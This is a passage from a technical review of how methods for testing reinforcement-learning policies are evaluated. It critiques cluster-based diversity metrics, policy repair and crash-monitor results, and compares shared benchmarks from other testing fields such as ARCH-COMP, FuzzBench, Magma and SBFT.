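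Bartlett and colleagues conclude that knee-point selection consistently produces more varied failures than selecting the riskiest input. Their figures support this on Parking, where knee-point selection covered up to 7 clusters and selecting the riskiest input covered no more than 4. The figures for the self-driving car don't support it, since knee-point selection covered 5 or 5.5 clusters there and selecting the riskiest input covered 6.

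### How cluster counts go wrong

Kang and colleagues adopted the same clustering method for their comparison of fuzzers. Each number in the table is an average over five runs.

| Method | BipedalWalker, input clusters | BipedalWalker, trajectory clusters | CARLA, input clusters | CARLA, trajectory clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
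| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz has the most varied inputs and QDFuzz the most varied trajectories, and each has the lowest possible score on the other measure. (The article's text once calls the score of 8.0 output diversity, but its table lists it under inputs.) A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore rank either method first for diversity, depending on which it chose. QDFuzz also leads random testing by only 0.6 clusters, less than half a standard error, so a search designed for variety did not find measurably more kinds of behaviour here than random inputs did.

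The many scores of exactly 2.0 probably come from the clustering procedure. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so the procedure starts with two and uses more only if that improves the silhouette score by at least 20%. Failures that fill the input space evenly form no separate groups, so their score stays at 2.0, while three tight bunches of nearly identical inputs would score 3. The cluster count therefore measures how clumped the failures are, which can be the opposite of how widely they are spread.

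This may explain SeqDivFuzz's score of 8.0. It found only 97 crashes on BipedalWalker, and a small sample in 15 dimensions can appear clustered by chance. Its score also had a standard deviation of about 6 over the five runs. Random testing scored 2.0, although it found 8,026 crashes from inputs drawn across the whole space. If all the methods had shared one set of clusters, as in Biagiola and Tonella's study, those crashes would almost certainly have fallen into more than two of them. Kang and colleagues therefore seem to have clustered each method's crashes separately.

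To check whether clusters correspond to causes, Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes. In the two crashes from one cluster, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In the two from another, it failed to recover its balance and fell backwards. This suggests that trajectory clusters can correspond to causes, but four crashes are too few to establish that each of the 16 clusters represents a different weakness.

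Kang and colleagues also found that different fuzzers almost never crashed the policy from the same initial state. They infer that the fuzzers explore different regions, and they recommend combining them. But if they compared exact states, almost any two runs would give this result. Even if each of BipedalWalker's 15 numbers had only four possible values, two runs of random testing would share about three of their roughly 8,000 crashes. Comparing two runs of the same fuzzer would show how much overlap to expect.

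### Why DreamTest uses 39 different cluster counts

Xu and colleagues compute cluster coverage for every number of clusters k from 2 to 40, because a method that leads when the clusters are broad may fall behind when they are narrow. At each k, they use the same clusters for all methods.

With ranking, DreamTest covers the most clusters at almost every k on Parking and Humanoid. On DonkeyCar, several other predictors cover more at small k, but DreamTest leads at larger k. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest's few novel failures on DonkeyCar cover an average of 1.1 clusters per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

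The sweep prevents researchers from picking a favourable k, but coverage still depends on the number of failures. If n failures fall at random into k equally likely clusters, the expected number of clusters covered is k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ). On DonkeyCar, DreamTest finds about 12 novel failures with ranking, and the best other predictor finds about 7.

| Number of clusters k | Expected coverage with 12 failures | Expected coverage with 7 failures |
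|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

Both methods cover every cluster at k = 2. At k = 40, coverage is close to a count of failures, so DreamTest would lead even if its failures were no more varied than the other method's. Comparing equal-sized samples would solve this problem too. Xu and colleagues describe clusters as proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

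The signals used to describe an episode matter as much as k. For DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues cluster episodes by the car's distance from the centre of the road, while Biagiola and Tonella cluster them by its position. Two cars that drift off the outside of different bends may fall into the same cluster by distance from the centre but different clusters by position. A setting record therefore needs to specify which signals the evaluator used for clustering.

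### What a complete map of failures adds

Some papers compare methods with plots instead of numbers, often using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay together. Mazouni and Gotlieb used it to plot the failures found by MDPFuzz, Fuzzer and random testing. On four of their seven use cases, the three methods' failures were evenly mixed. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing's failures were widespread, while the fuzzers' failures were concentrated in groups that random testing covered less.

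Mazouni and Gotlieb caution that these plots compress up to 406 dimensions into two. The sizes and densities of groups on a t-SNE plot are unreliable, as are the distances between them, and changing a setting can produce a different plot. The plots also contain only failures that at least one method found, so a region that every method missed leaves no visible gap.

A complete map of the input space would show such a region. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's map of Lunar Lander, the 4 million evenly spaced pushes correspond to a grid of 2,000 by 2,000, with about one unit between neighbours. About 0.5% of the pushes failed, or roughly 20,000. The failures were unevenly spread, with a dense area in the lower right corner.

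Such a map can provide the total that other measures lack. An evaluator could join neighbouring failing pushes into regions R₁ to Rₘ and calculate what share of them a method reached:

region recall = (number of regions with at least one failure in E) / m

Suppose one region contains 10,000 failing pushes, or 0.25% of the input space, and another contains 100, or 0.0025%. In 5,000 random tests, a tester would expect 12 or 13 failures in the large region but have only about a 12% chance of finding any in the small one. A fuzzer that spent its whole budget in the large region could find hundreds of failures and still have lower recall than a method that found one failure in each region.

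The evaluator would have to set a minimum size for a region, since a ragged border could otherwise produce hundreds of tiny ones. A region also doesn't necessarily correspond to a single defect, because the lander might crash for two different reasons within one region, or for the same reason in two. Clustering the trajectories of all 20,000 failures would help, because the evaluator could then calculate what share of the known behaviours each method found.

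For larger input spaces, an evaluator could pool the failures from long runs of many methods and treat the pool as the total. This total omits any failures that all the methods missed. Planting defects avoids this problem, but only for the defects someone thought to plant.

Recall measures spread, which is different from the probability of failure in use. If q(x) is how often push x occurs in real landings, the evaluator can weight each region by its total q:

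weighted recall = (sum of q(x) over the regions found) / (sum of q(x) over all failing regions)

Suppose strong pushes into the corner of the map occur in one landing in a million, while a small failing region near the centre is hit in one landing in a thousand. A method that finds only the corner has an unweighted recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 0.1%. Someone deciding whether to launch the craft needs the weighted figure, but the unweighted one may be more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, since q is often unknown and can change when the craft flies somewhere new.

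### Does variety help to repair a policy?

Mazouni and colleagues argue that varied failures are useful for improving a policy. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the BipedalWalker policy on crashes from each method. They left out MountainCar because they considered it too simple for a meaningful test, and CARLA because it would have taken more than a month of training.

Each method first tested the policy for 12 hours. Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of the policy on 10,000 steps from the resulting crashes and 90,000 from its original training data. They made each crash step ten times as likely to be sampled, so about 53% of the training samples came from crashes. Since every method supplied the same number of steps, none could benefit simply from finding more crashes. Each method then tested the policy repaired with its own crashes for another 12 hours.

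QDFuzz showed the largest improvement, finding 2,418 crashes before the repair and 1,414 afterwards, a reduction of 41.5%. The reductions for the other methods ranged from 0% for CureFuzz to 19.5% for MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues attribute QDFuzz's result to the variety and quality of its crashes.

Their cross-evaluation, in which each method also tested the policies repaired with crashes found by the other methods, gave a different result. The table shows how the number of crashes changed under three of the testing methods. The last column shows the repaired policy's failure rate on a separate set of 1,000 random inputs. Before the repair, that rate was 1.6%.

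| Source of the crashes used for repair | Trajectory clusters | Crashes found by random testing | Crashes found by MDPFuzz | Crashes found by QDFuzz | General failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 15.8 | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 13.0 | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | 1.7% |
| G-Model | 2.0 | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | 1.3% |
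| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | 1.6% |
| QDFuzz | 16.4 | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | 1.9% |

QDFuzz found far fewer crashes after almost every repair, and repairing with crashes from four of the other five sources reduced its count more than repairing with its own did. The 41.5% therefore reflects how QDFuzz tests a policy more than how well its crashes repair one. Random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in the policy after it was repaired with QDFuzz's crashes than before.

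The three methods missing from the table are less informative as tests. CureFuzz found 785 to 804 crashes after every repair, which suggests that it had reached a limit. SeqDivFuzz found only 75 to 105, so much of the variation could be chance. G-Model found 8% to 20% fewer crashes whatever the source.

SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced the most consistent repair. Afterwards, all six methods found fewer crashes, by 2.0% for CureFuzz and by 6.7% to 79.5% for the other five. Kang and colleagues credit SeqDivFuzz's removal of redundant episodes, which would support the case for variety. But its crashes had the lowest possible number of trajectory clusters, while QDFuzz's had the highest number and made the policy worse under two of the three tests in the table. The number of input clusters fits the results better, since SeqDivFuzz has 8.0 and all the others have 2.0. This is weak evidence that varied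 inputs were the reason, because it comes from a single method with a very unstable score.

The general failure rates are too imprecise to settle the matter. After the QDFuzz repair, the rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, or from 16 failures to 19. Kang and colleagues report that 1.5% of the tests were regressions, which are failures on tests the policy had passed before the repair. So 15 of the 19 failures were new, and the repair had fixed 12 of the original 16. If repairs and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time.

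All six repairs followed this pattern, each fixing between 10 and 14 of the original failures and introducing between 9 and 20 new ones. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced old failures with new ones more than it reduced the total. If the simulator was partly random, some outcomes would also have changed without any training.

The 12-hour counts involve many more tests, but a method may complete fewer tests in that time if the robot stays upright longer, because each episode then lasts longer. Kang and colleagues do not report how many tests each method ran on the repaired policies. They also give no spread for the repair results, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated.

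These results come from one policy in one environment, but they suggest that a repair can appear successful when tested with the fuzzer that supplied the crashes and still make the policy worse under another test. Evaluators should therefore test repairs with at least one other method and on a large set of random inputs. The results do not establish that more varied crashes lead to better repairs.

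### Training a monitor on the crashes

Kang and colleagues also used the BipedalWalker crashes to train a safety monitor, a classifier that predicts from the policy's observations and actions whether the episode will end in a crash. They trained it on the last 25 steps before each crash and on random 25-step stretches of successful episodes. Crashes made up 30% of the data.

The monitors were between 93% and 100% accurate, including on crashes from methods they had not trained on. In most combinations, they raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of successful episodes, and the highest rate was 5.16%. However, on data with a 30% share of crashes, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. The monitor trained on random testing's crashes was 93.17% accurate on CureFuzz's, with a false alarm rate of 0.24%. If the test data had the same share of crashes, this monitor missed about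 22% of them.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when crashes are rare. A successful episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps. If each had an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, about 2.8% of successful episodes would trigger one, while only 1.6% of all episodes end in a crash. The study also doesn't establish how early a monitor can warn of a crash, because the 25 steps end at the crash and may include the fall itself.

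Greater trajectory variety did not produce more accurate monitors. Monitors trained on crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz and QDFuzz, which had 13 to 16 trajectory clusters, averaged about 97% accuracy across the six sets of crashes. Monitors trained on crashes from CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz, which had two clusters each, averaged more than 98% but raised more false alarms. The crashes in the second group may have features that the cluster count does not capture.

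### Testing the effect of variety directly

The six methods differ in many ways besides the variety of faults they find, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of variety on repair. An evaluator could instead use crashes from a single method. MDPFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker fall into about 13 trajectory clusters, which is enough to build two sets of 10,000 crash steps. One set would come from a single cluster, and the other would draw equally from all of them. A control policy would train only on normal steps.

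The evaluator could fine-tune ten copies of the policy on each set, and ten more as controls, then run all 30 on the same 100,000 random inputs. At about 0.10 seconds per episode, testing each copy would take less than three hours. If the copies trained on all 13 clusters failed less often than those trained on one, variety would have helped repair the policy. Repeating the experiment with input clusters would show which kind of variety a shared framework should measure.

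## What shared evaluations in other testing fields required

Researchers who test control systems, conventional software or self-driving cars have compared their tools on shared cases for years. Their reports describe who did the work, what resources it took and which rules the organisers had to change.

### ARCH-COMP: replaying every reported violation

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that test or verify control systems. In its falsification category, entrants search for inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement. Eight tools took part in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The shared models include an automatic transmission, a pacemaker and a line of five cars. Two models have neural-network controllers, which makes the category the closest precedent for policy testing, although the report describes neither controller as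 trained by reinforcement learning.

Each requirement is a formula in temporal logic, which states what must be true and when. One requirement for the transmission is

□[0,20] v < 120

It means the speed v must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Most of the tools convert such a formula into a number called robustness, which measures how close the system came to a violation. Here, robustness is the smallest value of 120 − v in those 20 seconds, so a car that peaks at 112 scores 8. The tools then search for a score below zero.

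Each tool controls the throttle and brake over time, so the input space depends on how often it may change them. The organisers therefore run two versions of most tasks. In Instance 1, each tool chooses the shape of its signals. In Instance 2, all tools use the same format, in which the throttle and brake change at most once every five seconds.

The format can matter more than the search algorithm. Another requirement is that the transmission must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing found a violation in only 1 of 10 runs in Instance 1, after 923 simulations, but in all 10 runs in Instance 2, after an average of 21. For the same requirement on second gear, the average rose from 4 simulations in Instance 1 to 74 in Instance 2.

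Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The report gives the number of successful runs and the mean and median number of simulations in those runs. Readers need both the success count and the simulation figures to compare tools. On one requirement for the line of cars in Instance 2, the tool ATheNA averaged fewer simulations than random testing (47 versus 397) but succeeded in fewer runs (three versus six).

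Entrants run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations. Since 2021, the organisers have replayed these inputs with an independent checker. It tests whether each input is within the permitted range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with that result. In 2026, the checker rejected some inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees and had to be below that. The original values were just below the limit, but saving them in the required file format had rounded them up. The checker also failed to confirm some violations from the tool FalCAuN, which examines the system only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between.

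These checks do not confirm how many simulations a tool needed. The organisers have to trust that number or run the tool themselves. In a separate part of the competition, entrants submit their tools in software containers, and an automated system runs them all on the same hardware (*ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, 2026).

The rules on tuning are looser. Entrants agreed that their settings must be "reasonable" and must not build in knowledge of the solution, but they use common sense to judge this. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a guidance function for every requirement. Their function for the first-gear rule does not use robustness and steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. Even with this hint, ATheNA needed an average of 86 simulations in Instance 2, about four times as many as random testing.

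GLLMPro, a newer kind of tool, raises a different problem because it asks the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. It broke the speed limit of 120 on its first simulation in all ten runs, while random testing never did so within 1,500 simulations. Its prompts keep the original signal names, so GPT-5 could have inferred that full throttle makes a car go fast. The public benchmark could also have been in its training data. Testing GLLMPro on a new, unpublished simulation model with equally clear signal names would help separate the two explanations. Policy testers would need the same precaution for well-known tasks such as Lunar Lander.

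### FuzzBench: one company runs the experiments

Google released FuzzBench in 2020 as a free service for comparing fuzzers of conventional software. A developer writes about 100 lines of code to connect a fuzzer to the platform and requests an experiment, which Google runs on its own computers. By default, each fuzzer gets 20 runs of 23 hours on each program. The limit is 23 hours partly because Google's interruptible machines cost a fifth as much as standard ones but stop after 24 hours.

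Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) used the FuzzBench service to compare 11 fuzzers on 22 programs, which took 111,320 processor hours, or almost 13 years on one core. They estimate that a slightly smaller experiment could cost more than $2,000 on Google's cloud. When they repeated the whole comparison twice, the same groups of fuzzers differed significantly from one another.

The main metric is code coverage, the amount of a program's code that the test inputs execute. Metzman and colleagues prefer it to bug counts because real bugs are too sparse for a reliable ranking. They measure coverage with a tool that none of the fuzzers uses for guidance, so that no fuzzer has an advantage. Researchers can use the service while keeping their code and results private until they publish.

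Developers have used FuzzBench to improve their fuzzers as well as to rank them. libFuzzer's developers investigated a poor result on one database program and found a bug in how the fuzzer combined test inputs. The developers of AFL++ used FuzzBench results to turn off a slow opening stage by default. That stage can take several days, so a 23-hour experiment is biased against it, but Metzman and colleagues argue that most practical fuzzing skips it too. They expect a fuzzer tuned to their 22 programs to do well elsewhere because the programs are so varied. This is plausible, but only results on other programs could confirm it.

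### Magma: counting bugs instead of crashes

Magma is a benchmark made of real bugs that developers have already fixed. Its creators undo each fix in a more recent version of the program, which they call forward-porting. They then add a small check, or canary, that records when the conditions for the bug occur. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, distinguish three results:

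- **Reached:** the program executes the faulty code.
- **Triggered:** the input also meets the conditions for the fault.
- **Detected:** the fuzzer notices that something went wrong.

Suppose a program fails on images wider than 4,000 pixels. A fuzzer that gives the program a small image reaches the bug, and one that gives it an image 5,000 pixels wide triggers the bug. If the program keeps running with damaged memory, the fuzzer may not detect the bug. A thousand crashes from wide images count as one bug. In 24-hour tests of the latest version, AFL++ triggered 40 of the 127 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

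A canary can also unintentionally help a fuzzer. Many fuzzers favour inputs that execute new code, and the canary's check counts as new code. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers of device firmware, separates the fuzzer from the process that identifies bugs to prevent this.

Magma and FuzzBench have produced conflicting rankings of fuzzers. In Magma's 2020 results, Honggfuzz and MOpt-AFL did far better than the other fuzzers, and AFL++ was about level with the older AFL. In FuzzBench, AFL++ had the best average rank and MOpt-AFL did no better than AFL. Metzman and colleagues attribute this partly to settings. FuzzBench skipped the slow opening stage and turned on an AFL++ feature that Magma had left off. MOpt-AFL beat AFL when they ran AFL with the slow stage, but not when they ran AFL without it. Because a command-line option can change the rankings, a standard benchmark still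 needs a full record of settings.

The bugs are difficult to maintain as the programs change. Hazimeh and colleagues found that 57 of the 138 bugs in the 2021 version no longer fitted the current programs. They released an update only in 2025 and had to retire 11 bug patches. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) describes an independent attempt to restore 32 of the bugs. Undoing the original fix was enough for 17, and another nine worked after the researchers also undid later changes. They could not restore the other six. The most common obstacle was new code that checked or processed the input differently. A benchmark that kept bugs no input can trigger could penalise fuzzers for missing them, much like a policy test with no solution.

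### Guidelines that many papers did not follow

Klees and colleagues published recommendations for fuzzing evaluations in 2018. Schloegel and colleagues examined later papers and found that many did not follow the recommendations. Of the 150 papers they read closely, 61% used no standard benchmark and 63% ran no statistical test. The papers tested 753 different programs, of which 76% appeared in only one paper.

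These papers came from a larger set of 289, 74% of which had published their code. However, published code did not guarantee reproducible results. Two conferences offered to reproduce the results of accepted papers, and only 16 of the 57 eligible papers passed that check.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. They chose papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so the result can't be used to estimate how often fuzzing research fails to reproduce.

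| Fuzzer | Result with the original comparison | Result after the check | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN | More coverage than AFL | No significant benefit from its evolutionary algorithm | They added a version that chose mutation weights at random |
| FuzzJIT | 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli | 2% to 12% less | They reran the comparison; the original may have used an outdated Fuzzilli |
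| FishFuzz | 8.44% more coverage than AFL++ | 1.69% more | They stopped counting extra code that only FishFuzz had tried to cover |

As in the MDPFuzz replication, DARWIN did not do significantly better than a simpler version of itself.

The review also shows how incentives can distort a metric. Fuzzing researchers often report how many CVEs (public identifiers for security vulnerabilities) they obtained. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the rest were not yet public. One paper had six CVEs for the same bug. Policy testing has no such registry, but researchers could inflate counts of unique crashes in the same way.

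### SBFT: a common interface and a changing task

The SBFT workshop on search-based and fuzz testing holds competitions for tools that test self-driving cars and drones. In the 2026 car competition, tools had to order existing tests so that the failures came first (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). The organisers already had the results of 32,580 simulated drives, so they did not need to run the simulator or decide which new roads were valid.

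Each tool runs in a container and handles three requests: return its name, initialise with sample data, and return the tests in ranked order. Entrants received an example tool but not the test suites used for scoring. In earlier editions, each suite came from a single known collection. The organisers now draw tests at random from all the collections, because the old procedure could have made the evaluation predictable.

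The main score is the average percentage of faults detected. For n tests, of which m fail at positions TF₁ to TFₘ, it is

APFD = 1 − (Σ TFᵢ) / (n·m) + 1 / (2n)

If two of ten tests fail and a tool puts them first and third, it scores 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If it puts them eighth and tenth, it scores 0.15. A second version of the score weights tests by their simulation time, since a tool that finds failures in short drives saves more time. The organisers also record how long each tool takes to order the tests, and how much simulation time passes before the first and last failures.

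Only one tool entered. It produced an order for only 5,941 of 41,600 test suites (14%) and averaged 0.79 on those, compared with 0.50 for a random order. If a tester used a random order whenever the tool failed, the average across all suites would be about 0.54. A policy testing framework should state in advance how a crash of the testing method affects its score.

The task has changed repeatedly. In 2023, six tools generated tests for two driving systems, and the organisers judged both the failures and their variety, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023). *ICST Tool Competition 2025 Self Driving Car Testing Track* (2025) reports that a related competition at the testing conference ICST in 2025 attracted five entrants, whose task was to select a subset of tests instead of generating them. Changing the task prevents anyone from measuring progress between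 years, though it may keep a competition interesting.

Tools in the drone competition still have to create tests. According to the UAV Testing Competition's *Competition Overview*, entrants place obstacles in the path of a drone flown by the PX4-Avoidance autopilot. The targets in ICST's 2026 call are crashes and large deviations from the flight path. Entrants can choose between two venues, which rank them separately, and the metrics may change between editions.

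### Who would pay for CARLA and keep it running

| Evaluation | Who runs the experiments | Who maintains the cases |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH-COMP falsification | Entrants, on their own machines | The participants, in a shared repository |
| FuzzBench | Google, free of charge | Google, with outside contributors |
| Magma | Each user | A mostly academic team, with outside contributors |
| SBFT cars, 2026 | The organisers, with support from research grants | The organisers, using data from earlier research |

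A FuzzBench-style comparison of six testing methods for driving policies, with 20 runs per method and 23 hours per run, would take 2,760 hours on CARLA, or 115 days on one machine. Without a sponsor like Google, few research groups could do this for every new method.

ARCH-COMP's approach would take the organisers much less time. Replaying the failures from an average CARLA run of the updated MDPFuzz would take about an hour and a half, or about 15 hours if the organisers replayed each failure ten times. The organisers could also replay a random sample of the passing tests from the entrant's log to check that the entrant had reported them correctly.

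SBFT runs the simulations once and reuses the results. A set of 32,580 CARLA episodes would take about a week to produce and, at a failure rate of 7.2%, would contain roughly 2,300 failures. Researchers could then compare methods that rank existing tests, such as DreamTest with its ranking search, without running CARLA. Fuzzers could not take part, because a mutated input would have no recorded result.

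Old simulators need maintenance too. Magma's maintainers can move a bug into a newer version of a program, but a policy's behaviour depends on the physics it trained with. If organisers moved a policy to a new simulator version, they would have to measure its failure rate again and treat the result as a new use case. It would be simpler to keep the old version in a container for as long as it still runs, but someone would still have to be responsible for it. In ARCH-COMP, one person led the validation for all the tools, and the organisers postponed several planned improvements for lack of time.

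### Incentives and dissimilar goals

Researchers who develop a new method have little reason to run it on a standard use case where it might lose. They also have to spend time on an interface that may not lead to a publication. To encourage participation, ARCH-COMP makes entrants co-authors of its annual report. According to *Advances in Automatic Software Testing* (2025), Test-Comp, a competition for tools that generate software tests, aims to give developers publications and visibility, and offers computing resources to teams that lack them. A ready-made platform and a workshop are not always enough to attract entrants, since SBFT had both and received only one entry.

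Methods with different goals are also hard to rank. Khandait and colleagues let entrants skip tasks their tools can't handle, and decline to name a winner. They report the results of Part-X in a separate table because, besides finding violations, it estimates what share of the input space violates a requirement. Comparisons of policy testing methods could similarly use separate tables for methods that need a training log and for metamorphic tests.

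Results reported in separate tables still need checking. For the second-gear rule in Instance 2, Part-X found a violation in every run, but the reported bounds on the share of inputs that fail are both zero. Random testing needed an average of 74 simulations to find a violation on the same task, which suggests about 1.3% of inputs fail. The two tools may have sampled the signals differently, and Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these results in depth. An evaluator could check such an estimate directly on a policy whose failures had been exhaustively mapped.

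An overall ranking may also not show why a method does well. *Program Feature-based Fuzzing Benchmarking* (2025) points out that fuzzers tend to do better on particular programs, and proposes artificial programs whose features researchers can vary in a controlled way. A policy tester could do something similar by adding input dimensions to one small task without changing its speed.

### A policy has no faulty line

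Magma can count bugs because a developer fixed each one in particular lines of code, where a canary can be inserted. When a policy crashes a lander, there is no comparable place to insert one, because thousands of weights contributed to every engine command.

FuzzBench's main metric, code coverage, would give almost every method of testing a learned policy the same score. A typical policy network performs the same sequence of calculations for every observation, so a single step would execute nearly all of its code.

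Magma's three results make sense for a planted defect, such as a left engine that is blocked after certain pushes. A method reaches the defect when it chooses one of those pushes. It triggers the defect when the policy commands the blocked engine to fire, and detects it when the oracle marks the episode as failed. If the lander still lands safely on its other engines, the method has triggered the defect without detecting it.

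For natural defects, ARCH-COMP's unit is more practical because evaluators can count violated requirements without knowing what caused the violations. An evaluator could split the lander's oracle into three requirements: do not crash, do not drift out of view, and land before time runs out. Finding the same kind of failure repeatedly would not raise a method's score. The count would be coarse, though, because a policy with five different weaknesses that all end in a crash would violate only one requirement.
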